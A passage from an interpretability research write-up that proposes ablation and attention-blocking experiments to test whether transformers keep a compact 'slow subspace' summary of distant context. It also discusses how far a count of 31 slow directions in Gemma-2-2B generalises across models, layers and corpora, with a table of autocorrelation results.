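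If the slow subspace mainly carries context, deleting it should raise the loss much more on predictions that depend on distant context than on other predictions. A similar rise on both would suggest that the deletion disrupts the model in general. As controls, researchers should delete a random subspace of the same dimension and, separately, an equal number of fast directions with the same total variance. They should also replace the deleted values with their average over many texts instead of zero, because the model may depend on a constant offset in those directions.

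Anthropic reports a selective effect of this kind. When its researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions. Blocking part of a model's representations can therefore leave ordinary fluency intact, but this isn't evidence for a small fixed subspace, because the J-space may not be one. Anthropic's result also concerns how the model uses information, whereas the test proposed here concerns how far back the information comes from.

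### Blocking access to old tokens

Blocking attention would distinguish a stored summary from repeated fetching. A version with convenient lengths could work as follows:

1. Tokens 1–200 introduce the subject, a running count and an account number.
2. Tokens 201–400 continue the text with normal attention, so the model can form a summary there.
3. From token 401 onwards, researchers block attention to tokens 1–200 in every layer.
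4. They measure how much worse the later predictions become, separately for those that depend on the subject, the count and the account number.

A comparison run would start blocking attention to the same tokens at token 201, before any summary could form. If starting at token 401 does much less damage, tokens 201–400 must hold information that can replace the original text. Another run should block attention to 200 irrelevant tokens, to measure the damage from the unusual attention pattern itself. All runs should leave the first token accessible, because many transformers attend heavily to it regardless of its content.

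The closest existing experiment is the cache trimming by Oren and colleagues, but it did not target the tokens where a particular piece of information first appeared.

A model could perform well despite the block without a compact summary, because tokens 201–400 could contain copies of every detail in many dimensions. To test this, researchers could delete the slow subspace at those tokens during a blocked run. Because the block stops later tokens from retrieving the lost information from tokens 1–200, the drop in performance would show how much of the summary was in the slow subspace. The deletion would have to cover every layer above the one where the model forms the summary. Otherwise, the model could write the summary back into the subspace from copies elsewhere in the same vectors.

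The blocked run could also show where slow variation comes from. If the values along the slow directions hardly change after token 401, recent tokens are enough to maintain them. If they return to their average, the model had been recomputing them from the original text. The relay limit allows either result, since a later token can read tokens 201–400 directly. A stricter block that lets each token read only the previous 50 would force information to pass through several layers, so information could disappear at long distances even if the model had stored it.

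### How far the result extends

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of 31 slow directions in another model, layer or corpus. Luo and colleagues tested the same layer of Gemma-2-2B on a different corpus, the Pile. They also found uneven timescales but did not report a comparable number of dimensions.

Cagnetta and Acevedo provide the broadest related evidence, from five models and two corpora. In all five models, autocorrelation and the number of consecutive tokens for which SAE features stayed active tended to grow with depth. They also removed features from the deepest layer with an available SAE, during long stretches in which a chosen feature stayed active. The table shows how much this reduced the average autocorrelation within those stretches on the Pile.

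| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | One active but non-persistent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% |

The difference between persistent and non-persistent features shows that the persistent ones carry some of the autocorrelation. But three of them account for only 6–20% of it, so one or two features can't explain persistence within a stretch of text. This result fits either a subspace of a few dozen dimensions or a much larger one, because the researchers chose different features for different stretches instead of deleting one fixed subspace from all texts.

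A general claim about transformers would need recovery curves from several model families, including models much larger than Gemma-2-2B. Some effects of context depend on model size, as the reversed answers in Gemma 3 did, so a result from small models may not hold for larger ones. The corpora should include code, mathematical proofs, conversations, several languages, and texts much longer than 1,024 tokens.

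Each model also needs tests at early, middle and late layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that total autocorrelation rose steadily with depth, but that it roughly levelled off in the second half of the network when they subtracted each sequence's mean, as the slow-direction experiment did. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers is just before that half, so a count there could differ from one taken a few layers later.
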